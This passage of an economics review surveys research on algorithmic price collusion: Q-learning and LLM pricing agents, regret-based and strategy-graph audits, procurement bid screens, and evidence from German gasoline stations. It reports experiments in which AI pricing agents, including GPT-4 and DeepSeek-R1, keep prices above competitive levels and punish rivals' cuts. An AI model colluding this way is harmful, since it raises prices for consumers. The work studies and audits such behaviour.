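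Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show mathematically how learning errors can keep prices high. Suppose each seller earns 3 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. The low price is better whatever the rival does, so a program with no memory should learn to charge it. But while both charge the high price, each program correctly estimates that the high price earns 3. Eventually one program tries the low price, finds that it earns 4, and switches, and the other soon follows. The low price now earns only 1, and the programs' estimates of what it earns fall quickly because they use it constantly. They rarely try the high price, so their estimates for it stay well above 1, and before long both return to it.

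Each program compares an up-to-date estimate of what one price earns with an outdated estimate of what the other earns. The two programs experiment independently, but their errors are correlated because each one's profit depends on the prices both charge. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. They prove that it disappears if a program updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed, which requires working out what the prices it did not charge would have earned.

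Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) criticized the original experiment more directly in *Artificial Collusion*. After analyzing in detail how the experiment's Q-learning programs work, they concluded that the results gave no immediate reason for alarm.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) reply to this line of work in *Algorithmic collusion*. They accept that some high prices are "spurious" and trace them to one way of exploring. Some researchers start every Q-value far too high, so each price the program tries earns less than predicted and the program moves on to another. It therefore explores without ever choosing at random. Calvano and colleagues tested programs without memory in a market where the unit cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. Prices settled well above cost when the starting values were inflated, but with enough random exploration they almost always settled at about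 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs that had a memory and put heavy weight on future profit still earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit under random exploration, and they punished price cuts.

That explains a good part of the disagreement, but a drop in prices after a forced cut is weaker evidence of deterrence than it seems. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, repeated the experiment with programs whose only input was their own previous price. The rival could not detect a cut, so it kept its price high. The program that had cut its price still went lower in the next period and then returned to the high price. In effect it punished itself, at a loss, when it could have kept undercutting a rival that would never respond. Citing Epivent and Lambin, Calvano and colleagues also note that their own original programs punish a rival for raising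 its price as well as for cutting it. They call this puzzling but maintain that it is still genuine collusion.

The experiments therefore support both explanations, under different conditions. Patient programs that observe rivals' prices and explore thoroughly can learn pricing strategies that are close to best responses to each other. Programs that explore too little or lack the information they need can arrive at similar prices by mistake.

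### High prices without threats

Both explanations assume that high prices require either a threat or a failure to optimize. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved this false in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. In their model, one seller adopts a learning algorithm that guarantees low regret, so in the long run it earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have. The second seller then chooses its pricing with that algorithm in place. Prices end up well above the competitive level even if the second seller's pricing does not depend on what the first one charges.

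A small example shows how this can happen. Each day one customer, who will pay at most $10, buys from the cheaper of two sellers. The sellers have no costs and charge whole dollars. Seller B picks its price at random, charging $10 on 40 percent of days, $6 on 30 percent and $4 on 30 percent. Seller A's software learns which fixed price earns the most. At $9 it sells whenever B charges $10 and earns an average of $3.60 a day. At $5 it would sell on 70 percent of days but earn only $3.50, and every other price earns less. So A settles on $9, and B, which sells on the remaining days, earns an average of $3.00 a day. The customer pays $6.60 on average, while ordinary competition would push the price down to $1 or $2.

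B could do better for a while by charging $8 every day, but A's software would then learn to charge $7. One could call this ability to learn a kind of threat, but the software would adjust in the same way to any other change in A's sales, and it contains no instruction or learned habit of retaliating. An auditor who forced B to cut its price for one day would see almost no reaction from A.

All these mechanisms could produce the same prices, but they imply different things about the software and how to lower prices. If punishment sustains the prices, the software is serving its coded objective, and better software will not necessarily lower them. If the cause is poor learning, the software is failing at its objective, and a seller who installs a better program can profit by undercutting. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found in simulations that some more sophisticated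 algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, and suggest that better algorithms may therefore solve part of the problem. If prices are high without threats, a rule against retaliatory pricing would not lower them, because neither seller retaliates.

### Language models as pricing agents

Q-learning programs take a long time to settle. With settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, they needed an average of 850,000 periods, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and sellers could do some of the training in simulation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) names long training and the risk of exploitation by competitors as practical barriers to using the older algorithms. Large language models don't need training in a particular market, because a seller can give them instructions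 in plain English.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language models as pricing agents. They placed the models, mainly GPT-4, in a simulated market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, a model received recent prices and profits and its own earlier notes, then set a new price. They told every model to maximize long-run profit. One version of the prompt added that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability, and another added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units. Prices were above the competitive benchmark with both versions, but higher with the first.

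Such sensitivity to wording complicates the idea of a coded objective. A Q-learning program contains a formula for profit, whereas a language model's developers trained it for other purposes and the seller only describes the goal in words. Two sellers who both want to maximize profit can therefore get different pricing because they phrased the request differently.

In the earlier experiments, competing agents were usually identical or nearly so. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied agents that differ. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and told each agent to maximize profit over either a long or a short horizon. Each agent received its own prices, sales and profits but not the demand formula. In preliminary tests, the models came within 5 percent of the correct price for a monopolist and for sellers competing in a single period.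 The researchers then varied one feature of the market at a time.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive benchmark |
|---|---|
| Two short-horizon models | about 0% |
| Two long-horizon models | 22% |
| One long-horizon and one short-horizon model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both long-horizon | 21% |
| A model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
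| A model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Three long-horizon models | 36% |
| Four long-horizon models | 11% |
| Five long-horizon models | 3% |

Most differences between the agents lowered prices, but differences in model size did not. The larger model tended to set the high price and the smaller one to follow it, though they took longer to settle than two models of equal size. The rise with a third seller is relative to each market's own benchmark, and competitive prices usually fall as sellers are added. Keppo and colleagues found that their main results also held for GPT-5-mini, and that explicit instructions to avoid collusion made a difference.

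For an outsider, the comparison of horizons is the most informative. Only the stated goal changed, and the price rose from the competitive level to 22 percent above it. This fits the theory that sellers keep prices high because they fear future price wars, and the long-horizon models' written reasoning included references to avoiding such wars. But the long-horizon instruction could also simply make a model imitate the cautious tone of business advice about the long run. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments do not identify the mechanism, and they treat the written reasoning as only suggestive. They call an outcome collusive if prices are stable and high, a looser standard than Calvano and colleagues apply.

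### Retraining one seller's algorithm

Calvano and colleagues point out that courts and competition agencies can demand a company's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulation of its market, which they could never do with a human manager. But when the researchers gave new partners to programs that had finished learning, the profit index fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The programs then adapted to each other, and the index rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time. An agency that tested a company's algorithm against a rival it had built itself might therefore see nearly competitive prices from software that kept prices high in the real market.

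Courthoud proposes a test that keeps the rival's actual strategy. The auditor freezes the rival's program and resets the other program's exploration, so that it starts learning again from random prices. If the retrained program earns more against the frozen rival, Courthoud treats this as a sign of collusion. He reasons that the programs settled on high prices because they learned at the same time, so a program that learns alone can learn to exploit its partner. In 100 simulations, retraining raised profits both for programs that took rivals' prices as input and for those that took only their own. It did not raise profits against a rival that always charged the competitive price.

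A gain from retraining shows that a program had missed an opportunity, but programs can miss opportunities without colluding. The learning errors that Banchio and Mantegazza describe also leave profits to be made, so the test cannot distinguish them from punishment. The test can also miss successful collusion. In the half of Calvano and colleagues' sessions where each program already had the best response to the other, retraining could not find anything better, although the average profit index in those sessions was 85 percent. Courthoud's programs could choose from only five prices and sold more similar products, which may have left more room for improvement. The study compares collusive cases with a single competitive one, so it does not estimate how closely the gain from retraining follows the profit index.

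Courthoud considers forced retraining infeasible because random prices would cost the company money and every competitor's algorithm would have to stop learning during the test. He therefore developed a second version that uses only one company's records of past experiments, which show how much its program earned and how the rival responded. The auditor uses the latest record for each situation and price to calculate which pricing policy would have been best, then compares it with the program's. In the original market, the recalculated policy charged lower prices but did not earn significantly higher profits, probably because it relied too heavily on single observations. The method would also need a commercial system's complete logs, including the information used to set each price, and enough experimentation to fill them. Statistical audits based on regret also use the data that a seller's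 algorithm collects, but they estimate how much the seller could have gained from other prices.

### Mapping how algorithms respond

Another approach is to leave the algorithms unchanged and determine what price each would charge in every possible situation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, represent the results as a graph. Each point is a pair of prices, and an arrow leads from each point to the pair the two algorithms would charge next. Following the arrows eventually leads to what they call the attractor, which is either a price pair that repeats or a cycle of pairs.

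A market with two sellers and three possible prices has nine points. In one competitive equilibrium, both sellers charge the low price whatever happened before, so all nine arrows lead directly to the attractor, the low-price pair. In a typical collusive equilibrium, the attractor is the high-price pair, and any deviation leads first to the low-price pair, which punishes both sellers, and then back to the high-price pair. Only two arrows lead directly to the attractor, one from the punishment point and one from the attractor itself. Eschenbaum and Meylahn count these arrows, a measure called the attractor's in-degree. For each point outside the attractor, they also count how many points have a return path that starts at it or passes through it. The largest of these counts, the maximum betweenness, is 1 in the competitive example and 8 in the collusive one.

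Neither measure uses the prices themselves, the sellers' costs or customer demand. Across all 101 equilibria of the three-price market, the profit index had a correlation of 0.94 with maximum betweenness and −0.83 with in-degree. The researchers then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, some patient and some not, in the 15-price market. The correlations weakened to 0.67 and −0.67, so either measure alone accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in the index. With a different learning algorithm, the correlations were 0.66 and −0.41.

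The researchers also paired programs that had trained with different partners. The average index fell from 0.65 to 0.14, so prices were close to competitive, but the maps still had pronounced bottlenecks. Within this group, the index had a correlation of only 0.06 with maximum betweenness, but still had one of −0.46 with in-degree. An auditor who relied on bottlenecks alone could wrongly suspect sellers whose algorithms had learned to punish but were no longer keeping prices high. The auditor could also miss collusion if sellers answer any price cut by competing forever, because the map then has no path from the punishment back to the high price and looks competitive. Of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive, 27 involved a collusive strategy of this kind, although the trained programs rarely learned one.

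To test commercial software, an auditor would need a frozen copy of every competitor's algorithm and some assurance that the companies were using those versions. She would also need an enormous number of queries, because *n* sellers with *m* prices and a memory of *l* periods can face *m*^(*nl*) situations. Three sellers with 100 prices and a memory of two periods can face a trillion. Eschenbaum and Meylahn think that real systems are likely to use simpler summaries of the past, which would reduce this number. Real systems may also keep learning, choose prices partly at random, or respond to information that the auditor can't see, and the method doesn't yet handle any of these. A bottleneck may have an innocent cause, such as an operational limit, and the researchers have no threshold above which a map counts as suspicious. They recommend using the method as a screen to help an authority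 decide where to look more closely, alongside evidence from actual prices, such as studies linking pricing software to higher gasoline margins in Germany and higher rents in the United States.

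## Can a seller's own pricing record show that it is not competing?

The maps of Eschenbaum and Meylahn require copies of the pricing programs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that needs only a log of what a program did while in use. Under this audit, a seller counts as competing if every price it charges is close to the most profitable response to the market it faces, including its rivals' prices. A seller that helps keep prices high gives up profitable sales it could have won by charging less, and the log can show how much profit it lost.

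Each seller can pass or fail the test regardless of what the others do. Sellers can also raise their prices at the same time without colluding, because demand often rises for all of them together. Hotels in a business district, for example, can all charge more during the week.

### From a sales log to a regret figure

In each round, the seller's software gives every possible price a probability and draws one of them. The log contains these probabilities, the price drawn and the demand at that price, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. From the log, the auditor estimates the seller's calibrated regret, which is how much more it would have earned by consistently replacing each price it used with the best alternative to that price. For a unit cost *c*, the gain from charging *q* whenever the seller charged *p* is

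*G*(*p*, *q*) = average over all rounds of *π*ₜ(*p*) × [(*q* − *c*)*x*ₜ(*q*) − (*p* − *c*)*x*ₜ(*p*)],

where *π*ₜ(*p*) is the probability of charging *p* in round *t* and *x*ₜ(*p*) is the demand at that price in that round. The auditor finds the best replacement *q* for each price *p* and adds up the gains. If a price was already the best choice, it adds nothing.

The log shows demand only at the price the seller charged, so the auditor has to estimate demand at the other prices. Suppose 44 percent of customers would buy at a price of 0.50, and the software charges that price in one round out of ten. The auditor counts demand at 0.50 as 0.44/0.1 = 4.4 in those rounds and as 0 in all others, which averages 0.44. The method works even if demand and rivals' prices keep changing, because the software chooses at random when to charge each price. It becomes very imprecise for rare prices. If the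 software charged 0.50 with a probability of only one in a thousand, the auditor would count demand as either 440 or 0 in each round.

The auditor usually doesn't know the cost *c* either. Hartline and colleagues therefore calculate the seller's regret for every cost in a plausible range, take the lowest figure and add a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice the regulator's target, so it needs only one plausible cost that makes its regret low enough. Nekipelov and colleagues treated the unknown click values of Bing's advertisers in the same way.

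The patient programs that Calvano and colleagues trained would have high calibrated regret, even though they were good at maximizing their own long-run profit. When both charged 1.78, either could have earned about 10 percent more in that period by charging about 1.61. Calibrated regret ignores the retaliation that deterred such a cut, because it holds the rival's prices at what they actually were. Hartline and colleagues intend this, because they consider prices that depend on the threat of punishment collusive even when each seller's strategy is the best response to the other's. A seller can therefore fail the audit even if its software pursues its coded objective almost perfectly.

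### Why the best single price is too weak a comparison

A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what the most profitable single price would have earned over the whole log. Hartline and colleagues use a small market to show what this audit would miss. One buyer arrives in each round, with values for the two sellers' goods that are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer takes the good whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both goods are priced above their value to the buyer. Supplying a unit costs the first seller 0.1 and the second 0.2. If each seller charges its most profitable price given the other's, the prices are about 0.50 and 0.55.

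Now suppose the second seller always charges 0.66. The first can recognize buyers who value both goods at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns about 0.178 per round, slightly more than the 0.177 it would have earned from the best single price, about 0.52, so it has no regret by the simpler measure. But if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, it would have earned 0.171 per round from those buyers instead of 0.158. The extra profit from the low-value buyers hides what it loses by not competing for the others. Calibrated regret reveals this loss because it is calculated separately for each price.

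The simpler measure also fails when no seller has private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market in which one seller uses any of a family of common learning algorithms and the other manipulates it. Both charge supracompetitive prices for a substantial share of the rounds and earn more than they could in any competitive equilibrium, yet neither would have done better in the long run with a single fixed price. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the theory behind this result. A rival can exploit a seller whose algorithm guarantees only low regret against fixed prices, earning more than it would by committing to a strategy and letting the seller respond optimally. It cannot do this if the algorithm guarantees low calibrated regret. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot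 Collude* (2026) proves that algorithms with this stronger guarantee always satisfy a condition that rules out collusion, under a technical assumption about payoffs, while those with only the weaker guarantee may violate it.

One seller with low calibrated regret is not enough to keep prices competitive. In the earlier example of collusion without threats, seller A's price of $9 was its best response to seller B's random prices, so A would pass the audit. B would fail because it earned an average of $3 a day but could have earned $8 by always charging $8 while A stayed at $9. Prices approach a competitive equilibrium only when every seller has low calibrated regret, which is why Hartline and colleagues want regulators to require the audit of all sellers that use pricing algorithms.

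The same line of research has led to a dispute about the law. In the example with the low-value buyers, the first seller earned more than any single price could have earned, which shows that it had useful information. Sellers can also get such information from the pattern of past play. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that in some games, a broad class of learning algorithms with low calibrated regret cannot avoid producing such information. They conclude that new laws in California and New York, which try to suppress implicit communication between algorithms, work against algorithms that learn to compete. But the proof relies on games built for the purpose, and they also cite proofs that in some models of price competition, learning leads to ordinary equilibria, where no such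 information arises. It is therefore unclear how often the conflict would occur in real markets.

### Prices the seller never charges

The original audit works only if the software gives every price some chance of being chosen in every round. A seller can add random prices to any good algorithm, but this may be expensive. With 19 possible prices and at least a 1 percent chance for each, the software would have to choose at random in 19 percent of rounds. Some sellers also avoid certain prices, for example because they prefer $2.99 to $3.00.

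The 2025 version drops this requirement. Where the log contains no information about a price, the auditor assumes the demand that makes the seller look worst. Demand does not rise with price, so demand at the missing price can be no higher than at the next lower price the seller might have charged in that round. If there is no such price, the auditor assumes everyone would have bought. The result is the seller's *pessimistic regret*, the highest regret compatible with the log. The seller passes if this is low for some plausible cost.

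A shop that charges $2.99 but never $3.00 is hardly affected, because the auditor assumes equal sales at both prices and finds a possible gain of one cent per sale. But a seller that never varies its price will usually fail the audit. Suppose it always charges 0.60, its cost is 0.1 and a third of customers buy, so it earns 0.17 per round. The log is consistent with everyone buying at 0.55, which would have earned the seller 0.45. The seller therefore fails even if 0.60 was the right price. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think sellers should have to show that they compete.

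The audit evaluates only a seller's record, not the program that produced it. If a seller secretly tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and the competitive one comes up, the seller passes. No auditor could do better with the record alone, because it doesn't show what the software would have done after the other result.

Outsiders can rarely use either version. A researcher can scrape a shop's prices but not its sales or the probabilities with which the software chose each price. Even regulators may find that nobody recorded those probabilities. Hartline and colleagues show that an auditor can then estimate them by counting how often each price appeared within a period, provided that the software changes its behavior slowly, a condition they have no way to test yet.

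### A supracompetitive seller that passes

In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues also examined what happens when the auditor doesn't know the seller's cost. They simulated the market described above, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and 19 possible prices from 0.05 to 0.95. Both sellers used Q-learning, the table-based method of the earlier experiments, in a version with no memory of past prices. Each program knew its own seller's true cost and chose a price at random 1 percent of the time. They ran the simulation 100 times, for a million rounds each.

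In most runs, the programs settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65 and earned 0.169 and 0.122 per round. In the equilibrium that is best for the sellers, they would charge 0.50 and 0.55 and earn 0.159 and 0.114. The programs could not punish price cuts because they had no memory of them, so learning errors alone kept the prices high.

The researchers then audited the first seller. Its estimated regret was about 0.012 per round at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag the seller, but one who considered 0.3 plausible would let it pass.

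Better estimates of demand would not solve this problem. When the second seller charges 0.65, demand for the first seller's good is 0.93875 − *p* at any price *p* up to 0.65. At a cost of 0.1, the first seller earns 0.1694 per round by charging 0.60 and would earn 0.1755 by charging 0.50. But if its cost were between about 0.21 and 0.31, charging 0.60 would be the most profitable of the 19 options, and the seller's regret would be zero.

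Concern for the rival's profit would explain 0.60 just as well, as it would the prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. The first seller would charge 0.60 at a cost of 0.1 if it valued the second seller's profit as highly as its own. In fact the price came from a program that had the low cost and was coded to maximize only its own profit, which it did badly. This is another case of partial identification, because the audit tests whether some competitive objective with a plausible cost is consistent with the record, and a seller that passes may have had a different objective.

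The example also shows how little profit a seller may lose by charging too much. The first seller charged 20 percent more than the equilibrium price but, against a rival charging 0.65, gave up less than 4 percent of its profit. Profit changes slowly near its peak, so an audit needs a very low threshold to detect even a large overcharge, and that requires a great deal of data. For the 19 prices in the simulation, a target of 0.006 and a 5 percent risk of error, the paper's formula requires about 70 billion rounds even if the seller charges every price equally often. With the full margin of error, any seller would fail on a log of a million rounds, so the simulation compares the estimate alone with the threshold. The formula gives a cautious upper limit, and the real requirement may be much lower. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the method for online markets with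 very frequent sales.

A failed audit also has several possible explanations. An incompetent algorithm has high regret whether or not anyone colludes. Hartline and colleagues reply that good algorithms are readily available and that a seller has no sound business reason to use one that doesn't optimize. But a shop that deliberately charges too little, perhaps to attract new customers, also gives up profit in the current round. The shop would fail along with the sellers that charge too much if no plausible cost were low enough to explain its prices.

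### What would it take to know the cost?

American antitrust law treats some practices, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, regardless of their effect. It judges others by their circumstances, under the *rule of reason*. Hartline and colleagues propose the audit as a per se rule but would use the rule of reason to decide which costs are plausible. An authority would investigate the industry and exclude costs that no seller in it could reasonably have.

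In the simulated market, the investigation would have to establish the seller's cost precisely. Over the rounds in which prices had settled at 0.60 and 0.65, the first seller's regret is 0.006 when calculated with its true cost of 0.1, 0.003 with a cost of 0.15, and less than 0.001 with a cost of 0.2. An authority that could show only that the cost was below 0.2 could therefore show almost no regret.

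Supplier invoices and wage records might be enough to establish costs for a retailer that resells standard goods, but they would help less where the main cost of a sale is a lost opportunity. A hotel that sells its last room today can't sell it tomorrow morning to someone who would pay more, and this cost doesn't appear on any invoice. It also changes from day to day, whereas the audit assumes a constant cost. Profit lost on the seller's other products is a similar hidden cost. Allowing for such losses makes higher prices look competitive, but if the authority ignores them, it may flag a firm that is only maximizing its own total profit.

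Both papers suggest a better source of cost data when an outside vendor supplies the pricing software. Sellers have to enter their costs into such software, and regulators could require the vendor to log them. In the simulation, the log would have revealed the cost of 0.1 and exposed the first seller. A seller could still enter a false cost, but Hartline and colleagues consider this a different problem, because the seller, not the algorithm, would then be responsible for the high price. In the 2024 paper, they concede that sellers who act as if their costs were higher will escape detection when the regulator doesn't know the true costs. They point out that the law already has this difficulty with human sellers.

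### Using every firm's bids

Even an auditor who knows a firm's costs could miss some coordination. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that audits that examine one firm at a time can miss coordination that is visible only across firms. Auditors can sometimes examine a whole market in public procurement, where governments buy construction work and other services by auction and may publish every bid. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) studies about 7,100 auctions held by Japanese municipalities and about 78,000 held by a national ministry. Nothing suggests that the bidders, which were construction firms, used pricing algorithms, but the test requires only their bids. The lowest bidder in each auction generally won and received the amount it had bid, so anyone with all the bids can work out whether a different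 bid would have won, without a log of probabilities.

Losing bids just above the winning bid were surprisingly rare, so winners could often have asked for slightly more and still won. If a firm can raise all its bids by a small percentage and lose almost no contracts, the increase is profitable whatever its costs are, as long as they are not negative. A competing firm should not leave such gains unused. In the city of Tsuchiura, this test alone implied, at a 95 percent confidence level, that at most 87 percent of the bids could have been competitive.

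A second test is whether firms would have expected more profit from bidding less. In Tsuchiura, a bid 2 percent lower would have raised the average chance of winning from 22.6 to 66.2 percent. On those averages, the cut raises expected profit if the firm's markup over cost is more than about 3 percent. With a smaller markup, the firm may have been right not to cut. This test therefore has the same weakness as the regret audit, because every firm passes if the auditor accepts markups close to zero.

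Chassang and colleagues limit this weakness by applying both tests at once. A high cost explains why a firm did not bid lower, but it also makes winning less valuable and so makes a higher bid more attractive. The same cost therefore has to explain why the firm bid neither lower nor higher. If every firm's markup was at least 2.5 percent, at most 40 percent of the Tsuchiura bids could have been competitive. Earlier studies of American highway contracts estimated markups from 0.1 to 24 percent in Michigan and from 2.9 to 26.1 percent in California, so 2.5 percent is a reasonable minimum but not a certain one. Unlike the regret audit, the procurement test allows costs to differ from one auction to the next, but it considers only a few proportional changes to a firm's bids and assumes that winning one contract doesn't affect the cost of later ones.

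The results agree with what investigators found. Japan's Fair Trade Commission accused four groups of firms in the national data of rigging bids. After the investigation began, the gap around the winning bid disappeared in three of the groups but remained in the fourth, which supplied prestressed concrete. The firms in that group had at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time. But Chassang and colleagues stress that failing the test does not prove collusion, since firms with mistaken beliefs about their rivals could also fail.

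Some patterns appear only when firms are compared with each other. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes Japanese auctions in which all firms bid again if every first bid exceeded a secret limit. The lowest bidder in the first round was also lowest in the second more than 95 percent of the time, even when the two lowest first bids were almost equal, whereas the second- and third-lowest bidders changed places about half the time. Competition between firms with different costs cannot explain this pattern, but it would be expected if the firms had chosen the winner beforehand and the others were bidding only for show.

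Chassang and Kawai add that suspicious bids alone often give no grounds for legal action, because American law punishes conspiracies to fix prices, not high prices without an agreement. The bidding tests are also hard to apply to ordinary shops. An outsider can collect every seller's price for a pair of headphones, but no published rule determines how many customers a shop would have gained by charging 2 percent less.

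## What do prices in real markets reveal about the software that sets them?

Even without knowing how many customers a lower price would have won, an outsider can check how prices changed when sellers began to use pricing software. If margins rose only where sellers had competitors nearby, the software probably weakened competition. Economists have made such comparisons for gasoline in Germany and apartments in the United States. To infer what the software maximizes from a price increase, they also need a model of demand and costs.

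### German gasoline stations

Since August 2013, German gas stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time, and apps and car navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers. Assad, Clark and colleagues used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. The records don't show which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from changes in each station's pricing.

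Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the procedure in a summary with the same title. The researchers looked at four pricing behaviors that the software should change: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to a competitor's change, how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly they reacted to local weather. For each behavior, they found the week when it changed most sharply at each station. One sharp change could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two behaviors changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

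Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't. A capable new manager, for example, might install it and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Brand headquarters may subsidize the software, and the decision to do so presumably has little to do with conditions at any one station. Economists call the brand's adoption share an *instrument* because it affects whether a station adopts but should not affect the station's margin in any other way. With this correction, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent.

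Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after adoption only at stations with competitors. If the software raised margins simply by tracking wholesale prices or demand more closely, it should also help stations without competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 percent, compared with markets where no station adopted it.

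A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues identified adopters by three habits instead of four and counted about 30 percent of stations as adopters. Margins rose by 0.9 cents per liter at stations with a competitor in the same ZIP code and by 0.3 cents at those without one. But the plausible range for the second estimate runs from a fall of 0.7 cents to a rise of 1.3 cents, so stations without competitors may have gained as much as the others. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents from a base of 8.4 if both adopted. Both stations did so in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 such markets, and the plausible range is 0.8 to 5.6 cents, so the size of the increase is much less certain than the fact that margins rose.

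In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues conclude that the software learned collusive strategies, because programs unable to compete would have raised margins immediately, while learning to collude takes time. But the outdated profit estimates that Banchio and Mantegazza describe also take time to develop, so the delay is weaker evidence of learned collusion than it seems. The data also end in December 2018, so a market where both stations adopted in mid-2017 provides only about half a year of prices after the delay.

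The stations' reactions to each other are more telling. Once both stations had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to an increase. Calvano and colleagues' programs punished price cuts in a similar way. The method partly builds in this result because it identifies adopters partly by their faster responses to competitors, but that does not explain why only the response to cuts changed.

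The data also don't show whose software each station used. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems. If two neighboring stations had the same vendor, the vendor could have coordinated their prices without either program learning anything. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of gasoline pricing software to find out who supplies each station. Margins can also rise by a similar amount without pricing software. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes economist David Byrne's research on Melbourne, where large fuel retailers shared price information on a private platform and margins rose by about 30 percent over seven years.

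### Fast and slow sellers

Software that reacts quickly can raise prices even if nobody colludes. Brown and MacKay showed this in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), which models sellers that choose pricing rules instead of individual prices and may update their prices at different speeds.

In a simple example, two online shops have no costs, and each sells 20 − 4*p* + 3*r* units a day, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. If both choose their prices at the same time, each charges $4. Suppose instead that one shop changes its price only once a week, while the other's software reacts within minutes. The fast shop's most profitable reply to any price is $2.50 plus 0.375 times that price. The slow shop knows that if it raises its price, the fast shop will too, so it will lose fewer customers than if the fast shop's price stayed fixed. It therefore charges $4.78, and the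 fast shop charges $4.29. Both earn more than they would at $4, although each maximizes only its own profit and neither threatens the other.

An auditor who assumed the shops set their prices at the same time would calculate that the slow shop valued a dollar of its rival's profit at 42 cents. To avoid this mistake, she would need to know how often each shop can change its price, which an outsider can often learn by scraping prices frequently.

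Differences in speed don't easily explain the German results. Such differences should raise margins most clearly where only one of two stations has fast software, but Assad and colleagues found no increase in two-station markets with a single adopter. However, the estimate in the draft is imprecise and doesn't rule out a rise of up to 0.8 cents per liter.

### Whose profit does a price reflect?

Economists test whose profits a firm considers when setting prices, which they call its conduct. They first estimate how customers respond to prices. They use this to calculate the markup each seller would charge if it cared only about its own profit, and the markup it would charge if it cared equally about its rivals' profits. Subtracting each markup from the observed price gives two estimates of the seller's cost. Economists favor the theory that implies more believable costs.

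Consider two apartment buildings with different owners. The first owner maximizes its own profit plus a weight *λ* times the second owner's profit. If it raises the rent by a dollar, it collects a dollar more from each of its *D* tenants. It also loses *s* tenants, each worth the rent *p*₁ minus the cost *c*₁. A share *d* of the lost tenants move to the second building, where each is worth *p*₂ − *c*₂. At the best rent, gains and losses balance, so that

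*p*₁ − *c*₁ = *D*/*s* + *λd*(*p*₂ − *c*₂).

A weight of 0 means the owner maximizes its own profit, and a weight of 1 means it maximizes the two buildings' joint profit.

Suppose each building has 100 tenants and loses two of them for every $10 increase in rent, and one in five of those who leave moves to the other building. An owner who maximizes only its own profit sets a markup of *D*/*s* = 100/0.2, or $500. If the owners maximize their joint profit, the markup *m* satisfies *m* = 500 + 0.2*m*, so it is $625. If the rent is $1,500, the cost must be $1,000 under the first theory and $875 under the second. An outsider who doesn't know the cost can't tell which theory is right.

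A second pair of buildings can help distinguish the two theories. Suppose it matches the first pair, except that its two buildings are too different for tenants to move between them. Both theories then predict a markup of $500 for the second pair. If rent is $1,500 there and $1,625 in the first pair, the joint-profit theory implies a cost of $1,000 in both pairs, while the own-profit theory implies that the first pair costs $125 more to run. Unless something explains the extra cost, joint profit fits better. If rent were $1,500 in both pairs, own profit would fit better, because the joint-profit theory would require the first pair to be cheaper to run.

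The comparison works because the closeness of the two buildings changes the markup but, by assumption, not the cost. In 1982 the economist Timothy Bresnahan showed why such variation matters. When prices rise with demand, the cause may be a larger markup or a cost that increases with output. A change in how readily customers switch can separate these explanations because it can alter the markup while output stays the same. Berry and Haile extended the argument in 2014 to markets with many different products. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, conclude from their work that testing a theory of conduct requires an assumption about costs. If closely competing buildings also stood on more heavily taxed land, the test could wrongly indicate joint profit maximization.

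### Apartment rents

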